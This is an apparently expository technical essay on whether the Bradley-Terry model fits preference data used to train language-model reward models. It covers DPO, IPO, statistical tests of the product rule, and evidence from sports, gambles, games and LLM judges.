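With a margin of 3, two responses with equal scores would each have a 0.047 probability of beating the other. These probabilities don't add up to 1, so the score gap no longer represents the log-odds of a choice. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at a larger scale.

Other reward models do not use comparisons. For mathematics, developers can train a model to predict whether an answer, or each step in it, is correct. When developers do use comparisons, another language model often makes them, so the preference table describes that model's preferences instead of people's. Developers commonly set this judge to give its most likely answer every time. The table then contains only 0s and 1s, which no finite strengths can reproduce.

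### One free constant for each prompt

Adding the same amount to the scores of all the responses to one prompt doesn't change the gaps between those scores, so it doesn't change the loss. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt's responses form a separate part of the comparison graph with its own free constant.

Suppose two responses to a request for a poem score 5 and 4, and two answers to a tax question score 1 and −1. Scores of 0 and −1 for the poems and 11 and 9 for the tax answers fit the comparisons equally well, because the difference within each pair is the same. Yet this second set of scores ranks both tax answers above both poems, reversing the original order.

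InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero. They applied the same shift to every prompt, so it didn't make scores comparable across prompts. A trained network's weights determine all its scores, including a constant for each prompt. But these constants depend on the network's design and training, and a second network could fit the same comparisons with different ones.

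The constants do not matter for choosing among responses to one prompt. They also cancel when someone compares two language models by their average score on the same prompts. They do matter when a rule discards every response scoring below 1, or when someone searches for the prompts on which a language model does worst.

Comparisons across prompts would help determine the constants. Christiano and colleagues had such comparisons, since their clips generally began from different situations. For language models, Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, because their theory treats the score as a function of the prompt and response together. Comparing a poem with a tax answer would link the scores for the two prompts, and comparing a second pair would test that link. But it is less clear what people would mean by preferring a good poem to a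 passable tax answer, since they might just find one of the requests more interesting.

### Direct preference optimisation

A *policy* π(y|x) is the probability that a language model gives response y to prompt x. After fitting a reward model, developers usually look for the policy with the highest average reward, minus β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a *reference policy*, which is the language model before this stage. The penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the solution:

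π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) puts this expression into the reward model's loss. Both responses have the same prompt, so the terms with Z(x) cancel, leaving

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y+|x)/π_ref(y+|x)) − β log(π(y−|x)/π_ref(y−|x))).

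Training now adjusts the language model without a separate reward model. The table below shows the best policy for three responses with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 when β is 1.

| Response | Score | Reference probability | Best policy | Log-probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.386 | 0.2 | 0.421 | 0.744 |
| b | 0.693 | 0.3 | 0.316 | 0.051 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.263 | −0.642 |

Each ratio in the last column is the score minus log Z(x), which is 0.642, so the differences between responses are the same as in the original scores.

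The formula for the best policy holds for any reward function and requires no assumption about how people choose. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model only at the next step, where the loss turns a reward gap into a preference probability. Z(x) would cancel under any linear model, since all such models depend only on the gap. The logistic curve determines how large a gap each probability requires. If the preferences break the product rule, a sufficiently flexible policy reaches the same closest fit as a reward model trained on the same comparisons, because every set of scores for a prompt corresponds to some policy. Raheja and Pochhi likewise note that DPO removes the reward model but still converts pairwise preferences into scores.

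DPO's loss can also leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose people have compared only a and b, and two-thirds prefer a. The best policy in the table fits this perfectly, but so does a policy with probabilities of 0.1 for a, 0.075 for b and 0.825 for c. This second policy makes a less likely than before and gives most of the probability to a response that nobody compared. A separate reward model would have no data on c either, but the penalty for leaving the reference policy would apply throughout the later training. In DPO, as Raheja and Pochhi explain, the penalty is built into the form of the solution and does not constrain the training steps that lead to it.

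### When the data can test the product rule

If a prompt has only one compared pair, its comparison graph has no cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model can always fit the preference within that prompt. Any restriction comes from using one reward function for all prompts.

Suppose people compare one pair of answers for each of three prompts: a brief answer against one with an example, an answer with an example against one with a diagram, and a brief answer against one with a diagram. In each pair, two-thirds of people prefer the first type. A function that can treat each prompt differently fits all three pairs exactly. A function that looks only at the type of answer must give each type the same score for every prompt, so it can't match all three probabilities of 2/3. With equally many labels for each pair, its best-fitting probabilities are 0.615, 0.615 and 0.718. A poor fit may therefore mean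 that the function is too simple, not that any person's or group's preferences are inconsistent. A flexible enough function can also hide an inconsistency completely.

Sharing a function also lets a reward model score new responses, and some comparisons support this better than others. Pukdee and colleagues measure this by *connectivity*, which is low if two functions can nearly agree on the score gaps in the training pairs but disagree widely on the new responses. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them all on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 82% after training on UltraFeedback, 78% after training on a set called SHP, and 74% and 75% after training on two sets that emphasise safety. The safety sets produced larger score gaps than SHP but had much lower connectivity with the test responses.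 Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracy measures agreement with that model, not with people.

When people compare all K responses to a prompt with each other, the product rule gives (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 independent equations. For each of InstructGPT's prompts, that was between 3 and 28. A single person's ranking cannot test these equations. It gives every pair a probability of 0 or 1, and some choice of strengths will bring the model's probabilities as close as we like to those of any ranking, whatever the population's preferences are. A test would need many people to judge the same responses.

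Averaging the loss over pairs treats a ranking of nine responses as 36 separate choices. The Plackett-Luce model instead treats it as eight choices, each of the best response remaining. Lambert reports that the developers of the Starling language models used Plackett-Luce. The two methods can give different strengths even when the Bradley-Terry model fits the pairwise probabilities exactly. For the fifteen people in the first section, minimizing the pairwise loss gives strengths of 4, 2 and 1, which reproduce all three probabilities. Fitting Plackett-Luce to the same people's rankings gives strengths of about 4.59, 2.57 and 1. These predict that 64% prefer a to b and 72% prefer b to c, but the true figure is 67% for both.

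### Preferred and rejected responses from separate sources

Some preference data are created without anyone comparing two responses. For example, a developer might label a strong language model's response as preferred and a weak model's response as rejected. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such data have a Bradley-Terry representation if the two responses are independent given the prompt.

Let p+(y) be the probability that the preferred response is y, and p−(y) the probability that the rejected response is y, for a given prompt. By independence, the data contain y preferred to y′ with probability p+(y) × p−(y′), and the reverse with probability p+(y′) × p−(y). The odds of y over y′ are therefore

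[p+(y)/p−(y)] / [p+(y′)/p−(y′)].

This is a ratio of two strengths, so the product rule holds. The reward is the logarithm of the strength, log(p+(y)/p−(y)).

If a preference table is embeddable, some pair of independent sources would produce it, but the actual data need not have come from such sources. In ordinary labelling, a person compares two different responses, so the winner cannot also be the loser. The winner and loser are therefore not independent, yet the preferences may still fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

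The reward also reflects differences between the sources, some of which may have nothing to do with quality. Suppose the strong model answers a factual question correctly 70% of the time and writes long answers 80% of the time, while the weak model is correct 50% of the time and writes long answers 20% of the time. Suppose also that length and correctness are unrelated within each model.

| Response | Preferred source | Rejected source | Strength | Reward |
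|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 0.56 | 0.10 | 5.6 | 1.72 |
| Wrong, long | 0.24 | 0.10 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| Correct, short | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −1.05 |
| Wrong, short | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.15 | −1.90 |

Being long adds 2.77 to the reward and being correct adds only 0.85. A wrong long answer beats a correct short one with probability 0.87, although no person expressed that preference. The model fits these data exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem.

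Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can make the two sources independent by design, which guarantees that the Bradley-Terry model is appropriate for the resulting data. The reward may still not be worth maximising. They also warn that the model may not fit when someone makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two responses are then strongly dependent. If each original appears only with its own edited version, the comparisons still form no cycles, so any misfit would have to come from the function that all the prompts share.

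### Preferences close to certainty

Strong preferences make the scores sensitive to small errors. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) studies how much a predicted preference changes when the model's estimate of another preference changes slightly.

In their example, a beats c with probability 0.99 and b beats c with probability 0.98. The odds are 99 and 49, so the model predicts odds of about 2 for a over b, or a probability of 0.67. Suppose training instead gives a value for a over c that is 1% higher or lower, while b over c stays the same.

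| a over c | b over c | Predicted a over b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the last value, but their formula gives 0.995. The prediction for a over b goes from an even split to near certainty, although the two estimates for a over c differ by only two percentage points. When the probability of a over c is 0.99, a small change in it changes the prediction for a over b about 22 times as much.

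Bradley-Terry scores are sensitive to small changes in probabilities near 0 or 1 because the model converts probabilities into score differences using log-odds. A small change in a probability p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, which is 4 times at p = 0.5 and 101 times at p = 0.99. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that similar sensitivity occurs in any linear model with a smooth curve whose probabilities approach 0 and 1, so switching to Thurstone's normal noise would not remove it.

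If all combinations of the two known probabilities were equally likely, the formula would more than double the effect of a change in one of them on the prediction in about 7% of cases, and magnify it more than tenfold in about 0.3%. How often this matters depends on the data. The contractors who ranked responses for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the preference in an average pair was far from certain, though in some pairs it may have been nearly certain.

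Near-certain probabilities are also hard to estimate. A response that wins 99% of the time has a 37% chance of winning 100 comparisons in a row, and that record would look the same as one from a response that wins 99.99% of the time. Sun and colleagues' bound on a neural network's error in estimating a reward gap has p(1 − p) in the denominator, so they recommend comparing responses whose rewards are fairly close. In the example, asking people to compare a with b directly would avoid the problem. But comparing only close responses can also be a problem. In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, choosing rejected responses that were either very bad or very good lowered connectivity, and low connectivity was associated with poor accuracy.

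According to Raheja and Pochhi, Mohammad Azar and colleagues argued in 2023 that DPO overfits when preferences are certain. If everyone prefers a to b, the log-odds are infinite, and the loss keeps falling as b's probability approaches zero. The penalty weight β cannot prevent this, because any positive β multiplied by a large enough log-probability ratio can produce any reward gap. With β equal to 1, fitting even a 99.99% preference requires the policy to raise the ratio of a's probability to b's to 9,999 times its value under the reference policy. With only one label for each pair, every observed preference is certain, even if the population is evenly divided.

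Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

loss = (reward gap − 1)²,

where the reward gap is the same difference of log-probability ratios, multiplied by β, as in DPO. If a share p of people prefer a to b, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 2p − 1. This is 0.98 for a preference of 99% and 1 for a certain one, so strong preferences no longer produce extreme policies.

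IPO also fits preferences exactly only if they have a particular structure. For three responses a, b and c, the amounts by which the probabilities of a beating b and b beating c exceed 1/2 must add up to the amount for a over c. In the table of the fifteen people, the first two amounts are 1/6 each and the third is 3/10, not 1/3, so IPO slightly misfits a table that Bradley-Terry fits perfectly. If every pair is equally common and the policy is flexible enough, IPO's implied rewards rank responses by win total, as Bradley-Terry scores do. Both methods then put the Borda winner first, even when it differs from the Condorcet winner.

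### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not have to predict preference probabilities accurately. It is used to find good responses, so it only needs to rank responses in the same order as their true reward, a property they call *order consistency*. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores preserves this order. For example, replacing the scores 1.386, 0.693 and 0 with 100, 2 and 1 makes the predicted probabilities inaccurate but does not change which response scores highest.

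This allows simpler training methods, such as the one Sun and colleagues propose. An ordinary classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the predicted log-odds of winning serve as the response's score. If the fifteen people compare every pair, a wins 22 of its 30 comparisons, b wins 15 and c wins 8, so the odds the classifier predicts are 2.75 for a, 1 for b and 0.364 for c. The order is correct, but the score gaps imply that people prefer a to b with probability 0.73 instead of 0.67, and a to c with probability 0.88 instead of 0.80.

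The order of the scores is enough for *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several responses and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. It is also enough for measuring how often a reward model agrees with people's choices. Sun and colleagues say more generally that applying an increasing function to the reward does not affect the result of optimisation, but this is not true of every optimisation method.

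When training penalizes a policy for moving away from the reference policy, the result depends on the size of the score gaps. If the reference policy makes the three responses equally likely and the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the Bradley-Terry scores lead to a policy that produces response a 57% of the time, b 29% and c 14%. With the classifier's scores, the figures are 67%, 24% and 9%. Changing β could correct the classifier's figures here, because its score gaps are all too large by the same factor, about 1.46, but no single β can correct gaps that are wrong by different factors. InstructGPT's training used such a penalty, and DPO is derived from an objective that includes one.

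Average rewards also depend on the gaps between scores. Suppose one style of writing always produces b, and a riskier style produces a half the time and c the other half. If a, b and c score 1.386, 0.693 and 0, the two styles have the same average reward. Changing b's score to 1.2 or 0.2 keeps the order, but 1.2 gives the first style the higher average and 0.2 gives it to the riskier style. The same problem arises when developers add a helpfulness score to a safety score, since the balance between them depends on the gaps in each. A program that asks for human review when the predicted preference is close to even also needs accurate probabilities, not just the right order.

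Order consistency also assumes that a correct order exists. Sun and colleagues suppose that each response has a true reward, and that annotators choose the better response more reliably when the difference is larger. This is reasonable when annotators judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. When they want different things, there is no true order for the reward model to recover. The majority preferences may form a cycle, or the Condorcet winner may differ from the Borda winner.

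## Whether real comparisons satisfy the condition

If preferences break the product rule, the fitted strengths give wrong probabilities for some pairs, however much data goes into the fit. Researchers have looked for such misfits in sports results, video games, choices between gambles and the judgments of language models. They can't check the product rule directly, because it applies to the probabilities of winning and they only have counts of wins.

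### Chance departures from the product rule

Suppose a, b and c have strengths 4, 2 and 1, and people compare each pair 30 times. The expected counts are 20 wins for a over b, 20 for b over c and 24 for a over c, which satisfy the product rule. But these exact counts occur only about 0.4% of the time, and the observed counts satisfy the rule less than 1% of the time. With 31 comparisons per pair, the counts could satisfy the rule only if some option won every comparison with another, because 31 is prime.

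A test must therefore determine whether the departure is larger than chance would produce. The classical approach fits the strengths, then compares the observed and predicted wins for each pair. It squares each difference, divides it by Nq(1 − q), where N is the number of comparisons for that pair and q is the fitted probability, and sums the results. If the model holds and the samples are large, the total approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, one for each independent equation. With three options, the total then exceeds 3.84 by chance about one time in twenty.

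The table of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 came from pooling two groups with different tastes. If the observed frequencies equalled these probabilities, the total would be about 1.2 with 100 comparisons per pair, which would give no reason to doubt the model, and about 12 with 1,000. With millions of comparisons, even a misfit too small to matter would be statistically significant, so a test result needs an estimate of the misfit's size alongside it.

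### Makur and Singh's test

Makur and Singh built a test around such an estimate. They find the Bradley-Terry table closest to the real one, square the difference between the two tables at every probability, add up the squares, take the square root and divide by n, the number of items. The result, ε, is roughly the typical error in a probability. If a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with probability 2/3, the closest Bradley-Terry table has probabilities of about 0.62, 0.62 and 0.72, and ε is about 0.04.

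To avoid searching for the closest table, they use the Markov chain in which the preferred option takes the title. If π_a is the share of time that a holds the title in the long run, a table is embeddable exactly when

(π_a + π_b) × p(a,b) − π_a = 0 for every compared pair.

In the example, the shares are 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5. The left side is 1/30 for a over b and for b over c, and −1/30 for a over c. Makur and Singh prove that the combined size of these terms, suitably scaled, is within constant factors of the true distance. The proof requires that no probability is close to 0 or 1, that the comparison graph is well connected, and that options have similar numbers of opponents.

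Replacing probabilities with observed frequencies introduces a bias. If two evenly matched options are compared twice, the square of the first option's winning frequency averages 0.375, although the square of its winning probability is 0.25. Squared errors would therefore average above zero even if the model fit perfectly. Makur and Singh replace the squared frequency with w(w − 1)/(k(k − 1)), where w is the number of wins in k comparisons. For two comparisons this equals 1 if the option wins both and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. The correction needs at least two comparisons, so the test statistic leaves out pairs compared only once, and reward model data with one label per pair would contribute nothing to it.

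The *critical threshold* is the smallest ε at which some test can keep the worst-case probabilities of a false alarm and a missed misfit to a total of at most 1/2. If every pair has k comparisons, Makur and Singh prove that this threshold is of order

(nk)^(−1/2).

The exponent comes from averaging. For each pair, the corrected estimate of the squared error has a random error of order 1/k. Averaging over about n² pairs divides that by n, so a misfit becomes detectable once ε² exceeds a threshold of order 1/(nk). Ten options with 40 comparisons per pair give (nk)^(−1/2) = 0.05, and a thousand options with two comparisons per pair give 0.022. The actual thresholds for ε are these numbers multiplied by a constant that the theory doesn't determine.

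No test can improve on this rate. Makur and Singh prove this with tables in which every pair is even, except that each option in one half of the list has a small edge over one unknown opponent in the other half. No test can reliably tell such a table from one where every pair is even unless that edge is at least of order 1/√k.

Because the constant is unknown, an analyst has to set the cut-off from data. One way is to simulate many Bradley-Terry models with the same schedule of comparisons and take the value that the statistic exceeds in 5% of them. The other is to shuffle the real results by finding a cycle of wins, such as b over a, c over b and a over c, and reversing every win in it. Under the model, both directions of the cycle are equally likely, so many such reversals produce data that look as if they came from a Bradley-Terry model. In simulations with 10 to 100 options, the two methods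 gave similar cut-offs. Shuffling gave about the same cut-off even when the simulated preferences did not fit the model, with the higher-ranked option winning 72% of the time in every pair.

Even a small misfit can change a ranking. Makur and Singh construct tables with ε of order 1/√n, about the smallest misfit detectable with a fixed number of comparisons per pair. In these tables, one option has a larger long-run share in the Markov chain than another but a smaller win total.

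### Cricket and American football

Makur and Singh applied the test to two sports. For cricket they used one-day internationals from 1999 to 2017 between the eight teams that had met most often, leaving out ties and matches at neutral grounds. They ran the test on the most recent year, then the two most recent years, and so on. The statistic exceeded the cut-off for most of these spans.

Home advantage alone can make the data fail the test, so that result doesn't show that cricket breaks the product rule. The test treats a's home matches against b separately from b's home matches against a, and requires a to have the same chance of winning in both. Suppose all eight teams were equally good and each won 60% of its home matches. After pooling home and away matches, every probability would be 1/2 and equal strengths would fit perfectly, but a large enough sample would still fail the test. Makur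 and Singh attribute part of the cricket result to a home advantage visible in the data. A model with an extra term for the home side might remove much of the misfit.

Makur and Singh's second data set covered National Football League games between fifteen teams from 2001 to 2016. Bradley-Terry fitted these much better, especially over short spans, but the test statistic exceeded the cut-off over longer ones. They attribute this to teams changing over such a long period, so that no single strength can describe each team. Pooling seasons is then like pooling groups of people with different tastes. Sample size could also explain the difference, since a short span contains few games for each pair of teams, which gives the test less power to detect a misfit.

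### Other noise curves and exact probabilities

A failed test doesn't show whether the problem is the logistic curve or the whole idea of scores. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the approach to any linear model with a known curve F that meets some smoothness conditions, including Thurstone's normal model. The test fits the scores by maximum likelihood and measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the real ones. If Bradley-Terry fails and Thurstone's model passes, the logistic curve is probably the problem. If both fail, switching between these curves won't help.

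The detection threshold is again of order (nk)^(−1/2) when every pair has been compared. For sparser comparison graphs, Makur and Singh prove only that the threshold is no higher than this order. When the comparisons form a single loop, for example, their lower bound is of order 1/(n√k), much smaller than the upper bound when n is large. They also bound the error probabilities uniformly over time, so an analyst can keep checking the results as comparisons arrive. Repeated checks with an ordinary test would raise the chance of a false alarm.

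The quick test by Georgakopoulos and Tyros, which checks randomly chosen triples, needs exact probabilities instead of win counts, so it suits cases where a program can calculate them. Examples are a language model judge that reports a probability for each choice and simulated players whose strategies are known. Checking 110 triples detects an average error of 0.01 per pair with probability at least 2/3, and an embeddable table always passes.

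### Choices between gambles

The best-known evidence of cyclic preferences in individuals comes from a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each gamble had a slightly better chance and a slightly smaller prize than the one before it. Tversky selected eight people whose earlier answers suggested that they might choose in cycles, and offered each person every pair 20 times. Several of them usually took the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, where the chances looked almost the same, but took the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last.

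With only twenty choices per pair, someone who is indifferent between two gambles will split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time, and each person in the experiment faced ten pairs. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found that only one of the eight people departed from weak transitivity by more than chance could explain. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues later argued that a person may have a consistent ranking on every occasion but change it between occasions. The resulting frequencies can form a cycle even though no single ranking does, as with the rotated profile of three voters.

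This debate is about whether people's choices form cycles, but Bradley-Terry requires much more than the absence of cycles. If someone chooses the larger prize 60% of the time between neighbouring gambles, the product rule requires them to choose it 84% of the time between the two gambles at the ends of the series. Tversky's pattern, in which people judge distant gambles by a different quality than neighbouring ones, would break the product rule even if it were much too weak to produce a cycle.

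### Games with more than one skill

*On the Limitations of the Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) makes the same distinction for games. Its subtitle is "Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive". A game can have a clear order of players without having log-odds that add up as the product rule requires. Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers instead of one, which they call skill and consistency. A formula of this kind is

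log-odds of a over b = x_a y_b − y_a x_b.

If every y is 1, the log-odds are x_a − x_b, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the y values are positive but unequal, the players still have a consistent order, given by x/y, but a player with a low y has results closer to even against everyone. For example, let a, b and c have x values of 2, 0.5 and 0, and y values of 1, 0.5 and 1. The log-odds are 0.5 for a over b, 0.5 for b over c and 2 for a over c, so the probabilities are 0.62, 0.62 and 0.88. Under the product rule, the probability for a over c would be 0.73.

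If y can also be negative, the same formula can produce cycles. For example, three options can be equally spaced around a circle, with (x, y) equal to (0.894, 0) for a, (−0.447, 0.775) for b and (−0.447, −0.775) for c. The log-odds of a over b, b over c and c over a are then all 0.693, so each of these preferences has probability 2/3.

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, allow a sum of many such terms, each with its own x and y for every player. With enough terms, the sum can reproduce any table that has no certain preferences. To prevent overfitting, they limit the *nuclear norm* of the table of log-odds, which measures the combined size of the terms. They choose the limit by testing predictions on data held back from the fit. Comparing such predictions provides a second kind of test for Bradley-Terry, because a richer model should predict new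 results better only if it captures real structure that strengths miss.

They tried it on professional matches in the video game StarCraft II and in men's tennis, setting aside 30% of the matches in each for the final test.

| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010–2016 | 2000–2018 |
| Players in training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs that had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Correct predictions, Bradley-Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |
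| Correct predictions, Lee and Chen | 76.6% | 65.2% |

The log-likelihood of the test results also favoured the richer model for StarCraft II and Bradley-Terry for tennis. Lee and Chen attribute the difference to the games themselves. StarCraft players choose among many kinds of combat units, and one strategy can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. A professional tennis player with a marked weakness would soon meet opponents who exploited it, so the players who remain are all-rounders.

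The StarCraft gain is large, but it may not come only from strategy. The matches span several years, and the model ignores their dates. A player who improves greatly over that time will have a poor record against early opponents and a good record against later ones, and a model that can learn about particular match-ups will fit this difference. Because the published split doesn't separate early matches from late ones, fitting this difference would also improve predictions on the test matches. Training on earlier matches and testing on later ones, with strengths that can change over time, would separate the effect of strategy from that of changing skill.

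Lee and Chen also report that 70% of all sets of three StarCraft players violate strong transitivity according to the fitted model. This is weaker evidence than the improved predictions because it covers every possible set of three players, and 98% of pairs never met in the training data. If the log-odds for each pair were unrelated random numbers centred on zero, 75% of sets would violate strong transitivity. A quarter of all sets would form cycles, and in two-thirds of the rest, the best player's probability of beating the worst would not be the largest of the three. A model with little information about most pairs could therefore produce a figure near 70% even if there were few real violations.

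The tennis result also does not establish that strengths describe tennis well, because the limit on the log-odds restricts ordinary differences in strength as well as cycles. Under the limit chosen for tennis, the scores in a pure Bradley-Terry table could have a standard deviation of at most about 0.21, so a player one standard deviation above average would beat an average player only 55% of the time. Plain Bradley-Terry had no such restriction. A fairer comparison would leave the strengths free and limit only the additional terms, as the Bayesian model of Okahara and colleagues does by shrinking just the cyclic part.

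### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model to compare the answers of other language models. The AlpacaEval benchmark compares each system's answers with those of one baseline system and ranks the systems by how often they beat the baseline. This is similar to building strengths from a fixed option. If the product rule held, every baseline would give the same order.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the judges had non-transitive preferences, and that the ranking of systems changed with the baseline they were compared against. Comparing every system with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry to the results gave rankings closer to those from human votes. The fit averages each system's results over many opponents, so no single baseline determines the order, although the judges' preferences are still non-transitive.

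A benchmark also combines many prompts. Even if the judge followed Bradley-Terry exactly on each prompt, its average preferences between systems could break the product rule, as happens when people with different tastes are pooled. To test whether the judge itself is inconsistent, researchers need its preferences among three or more answers to the same prompt.

### The general preference model

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the two-number formula to reward models. Its *general preference model* takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a list of pairs of numbers instead of one score. Each pair contributes a term of the form x_a y_b − y_a x_b, and the sum of these terms is the log-odds.

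Some earlier preference models process two responses together, which also lets them represent cycles. But such a model must process 36 pairs to compare nine responses with each other, and its output can depend on which response comes first. The general preference model processes each response once. Swapping two responses always reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the order of presentation cannot affect which response it favors.

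Zhang and colleagues first tested the general preference model on four sets of cyclic preferences that they constructed from UltraFeedback, a data set that rates responses on several qualities. In one set, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats honesty. The general preference model predicted 100% of the test preferences correctly in all four sets, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9% correctly.

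The Bradley-Terry results are similar to random guessing on only one set, although Zhang and colleagues describe the results in general that way. A ranking of three options can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the best possible score on evenly balanced cycles is 66.7%, and three of the results are close to that. The test pairs were different from the training pairs but came from the same data set. The experiment therefore shows that Zhang and colleagues' model can represent and learn cycles, but provides no evidence that people's preferences contain them.

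For ordinary preferences, Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The table gives the average accuracy for each language model they started from, using the best list size for the general preference model.

| Starting model | Bradley-Terry | General preference model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 74.85% | 82.29% | 7.44 |
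| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 90.56% | 91.90% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 91.46% | 92.33% | 0.87 |

These gains can't come from modelling cycles, because RewardBench pairs one good response with one bad one for each prompt, so some set of scores would rank every pair correctly. The general preference model must have learned more useful features from the training data, or generalised better from them.

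Greater capacity is one possible reason for the general preference model's gain. It gives each response two numbers instead of one, so it can represent more patterns, cyclic or not. The gain shrank as the starting model grew, which would make sense if the extra numbers mainly made up for the limits of a small network. However, the extra layer is tiny compared with two billion parameters, so size alone does not fully explain the gain. The general preference model also scales each response's list of numbers to a fixed length and multiplies the log-odds by factors that depend on the prompt, while the Bradley-Terry model did neither. A useful control would be a reward model with the same additions that still gave each response a single score. If it closed the gap, cycles would not explain the gain.

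The gain was also uneven. With Llama 3.1 and the best-performing list size, accuracy rose from 88.55% to 93.58% on ordinary chat, but fell from 96.47% to 95.44% on reasoning and from 91.49% to 91.08% on safety. Zhang and colleagues chose the best list size using the benchmark itself, which slightly inflates the general preference model's results. However, every size they tried beat Bradley-Terry on average for both models in their main comparison.

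They then used the two kinds of model to train a language model and evaluated it on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Two training methods, two sizes of preference model and three rounds of training gave twelve comparisons. The general preference model led to a higher win rate in all twelve. But AlpacaEval also reports a win rate adjusted for length, because judges tend to favour longer answers, and on this measure the general preference model was ahead in only two. In one case, after three rounds, answers averaged 3,249 characters with the general preference model and 1,969 with Bradley-Terry. The general preference model's unadjusted win rate was three percentage points higher, but its adjusted one was 1.4 points lower. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect longer answers.

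### What a direct test would need

None of these comparisons tests whether human preferences among responses to one prompt satisfy the product rule. That would require at least three responses to the same prompt, with several independent judgments of every pair. If the true preferences were the 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 from the two pooled groups, a chi-squared test on a single prompt would need about 300 judgments per pair, or 900 in all, to have a 50% chance of detecting the misfit.

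Combining prompts reduces the number of judgments needed for each one. If every prompt had a misfit of the same size, about 360 prompts with ten judgments per pair, or nearly 11,000 judgments in total, would give a similar chance of detecting the misfit. Those judgments would show whether misfits are common, but not which prompts have them.

The tests above also assume independent answers, so each person should judge only one pair from each prompt.

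### Choosing responses without a single score

If preferences contain cycles, no response may deserve the highest score. Rémi Munos and colleagues' proposal, Nash learning from human feedback, replaces the search for the highest reward with a game between two policies. Each policy writes a response to the same prompt, and the goal is to write the preferred one. The objective is

max over π, min over π′, of P(π preferred to π′),

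where the probability averages over the responses of both policies and over prompts. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, at which neither policy can do better by changing. No rival can beat an equilibrium policy more than half the time.

Suppose a beats b with probability 0.55, b beats c with probability 0.6, and c beats a with probability 0.7. Then c has the highest win total, 1.1, compared with 1.05 for b and 0.85 for a. If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry therefore ranks c first, and a policy that maximises the score always produces c. But a rival that always produced b would beat that policy 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy produces a with probability 2/7, b with probability 4/7 and c with probability 1/7, and it wins half the time against each of the three options.

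When there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always produces it. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.9, Nash learning chooses a, whereas Bradley-Terry with equal sampling chooses the compromise, b. The equilibrium depends only on the preference probabilities, not on which pairs people compared. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and the result then depends on that policy too.

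Other methods keep the opponent fixed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the objective used by Azar and colleagues is to maximise the chance of beating one particular policy. Each response then has a single score again, its average chance of winning against that opponent, so cycles among the responses no longer affect the target.

Zhang and colleagues' method, *general preference optimisation*, updates the opponent in rounds. In each round, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, and the program scores each one by its average log-odds against the whole set. A least-squares fit of strengths to the log-odds would give the same scores, so within a round the method also discards the cyclic part. Cycles affect the result only because the opponent changes between rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the average of the policies over T rounds comes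 within order 1/√T of an equilibrium. Their game uses log-odds instead of probabilities, which can change the proportions in a mixed equilibrium, but it still favours a Condorcet winner.

Without a single score for each response, a developer can't discard every response below a fixed score, add a helpfulness score to a safety score, or rank responses from best to worst. Picking the best of several responses requires comparing them with each other and deciding what to do if the preferences form a cycle. An equilibrium policy may also have to choose among responses at random, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers.

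Nash learning also needs a model that predicts preferences for every pair of responses the two policies might generate. Training data with only one pair per prompt provide no direct evidence about cycles within a prompt. Any cycles in the model's predictions then come from how it generalises across prompts, and the equilibrium could reflect errors in the model instead of anyone's preferences.
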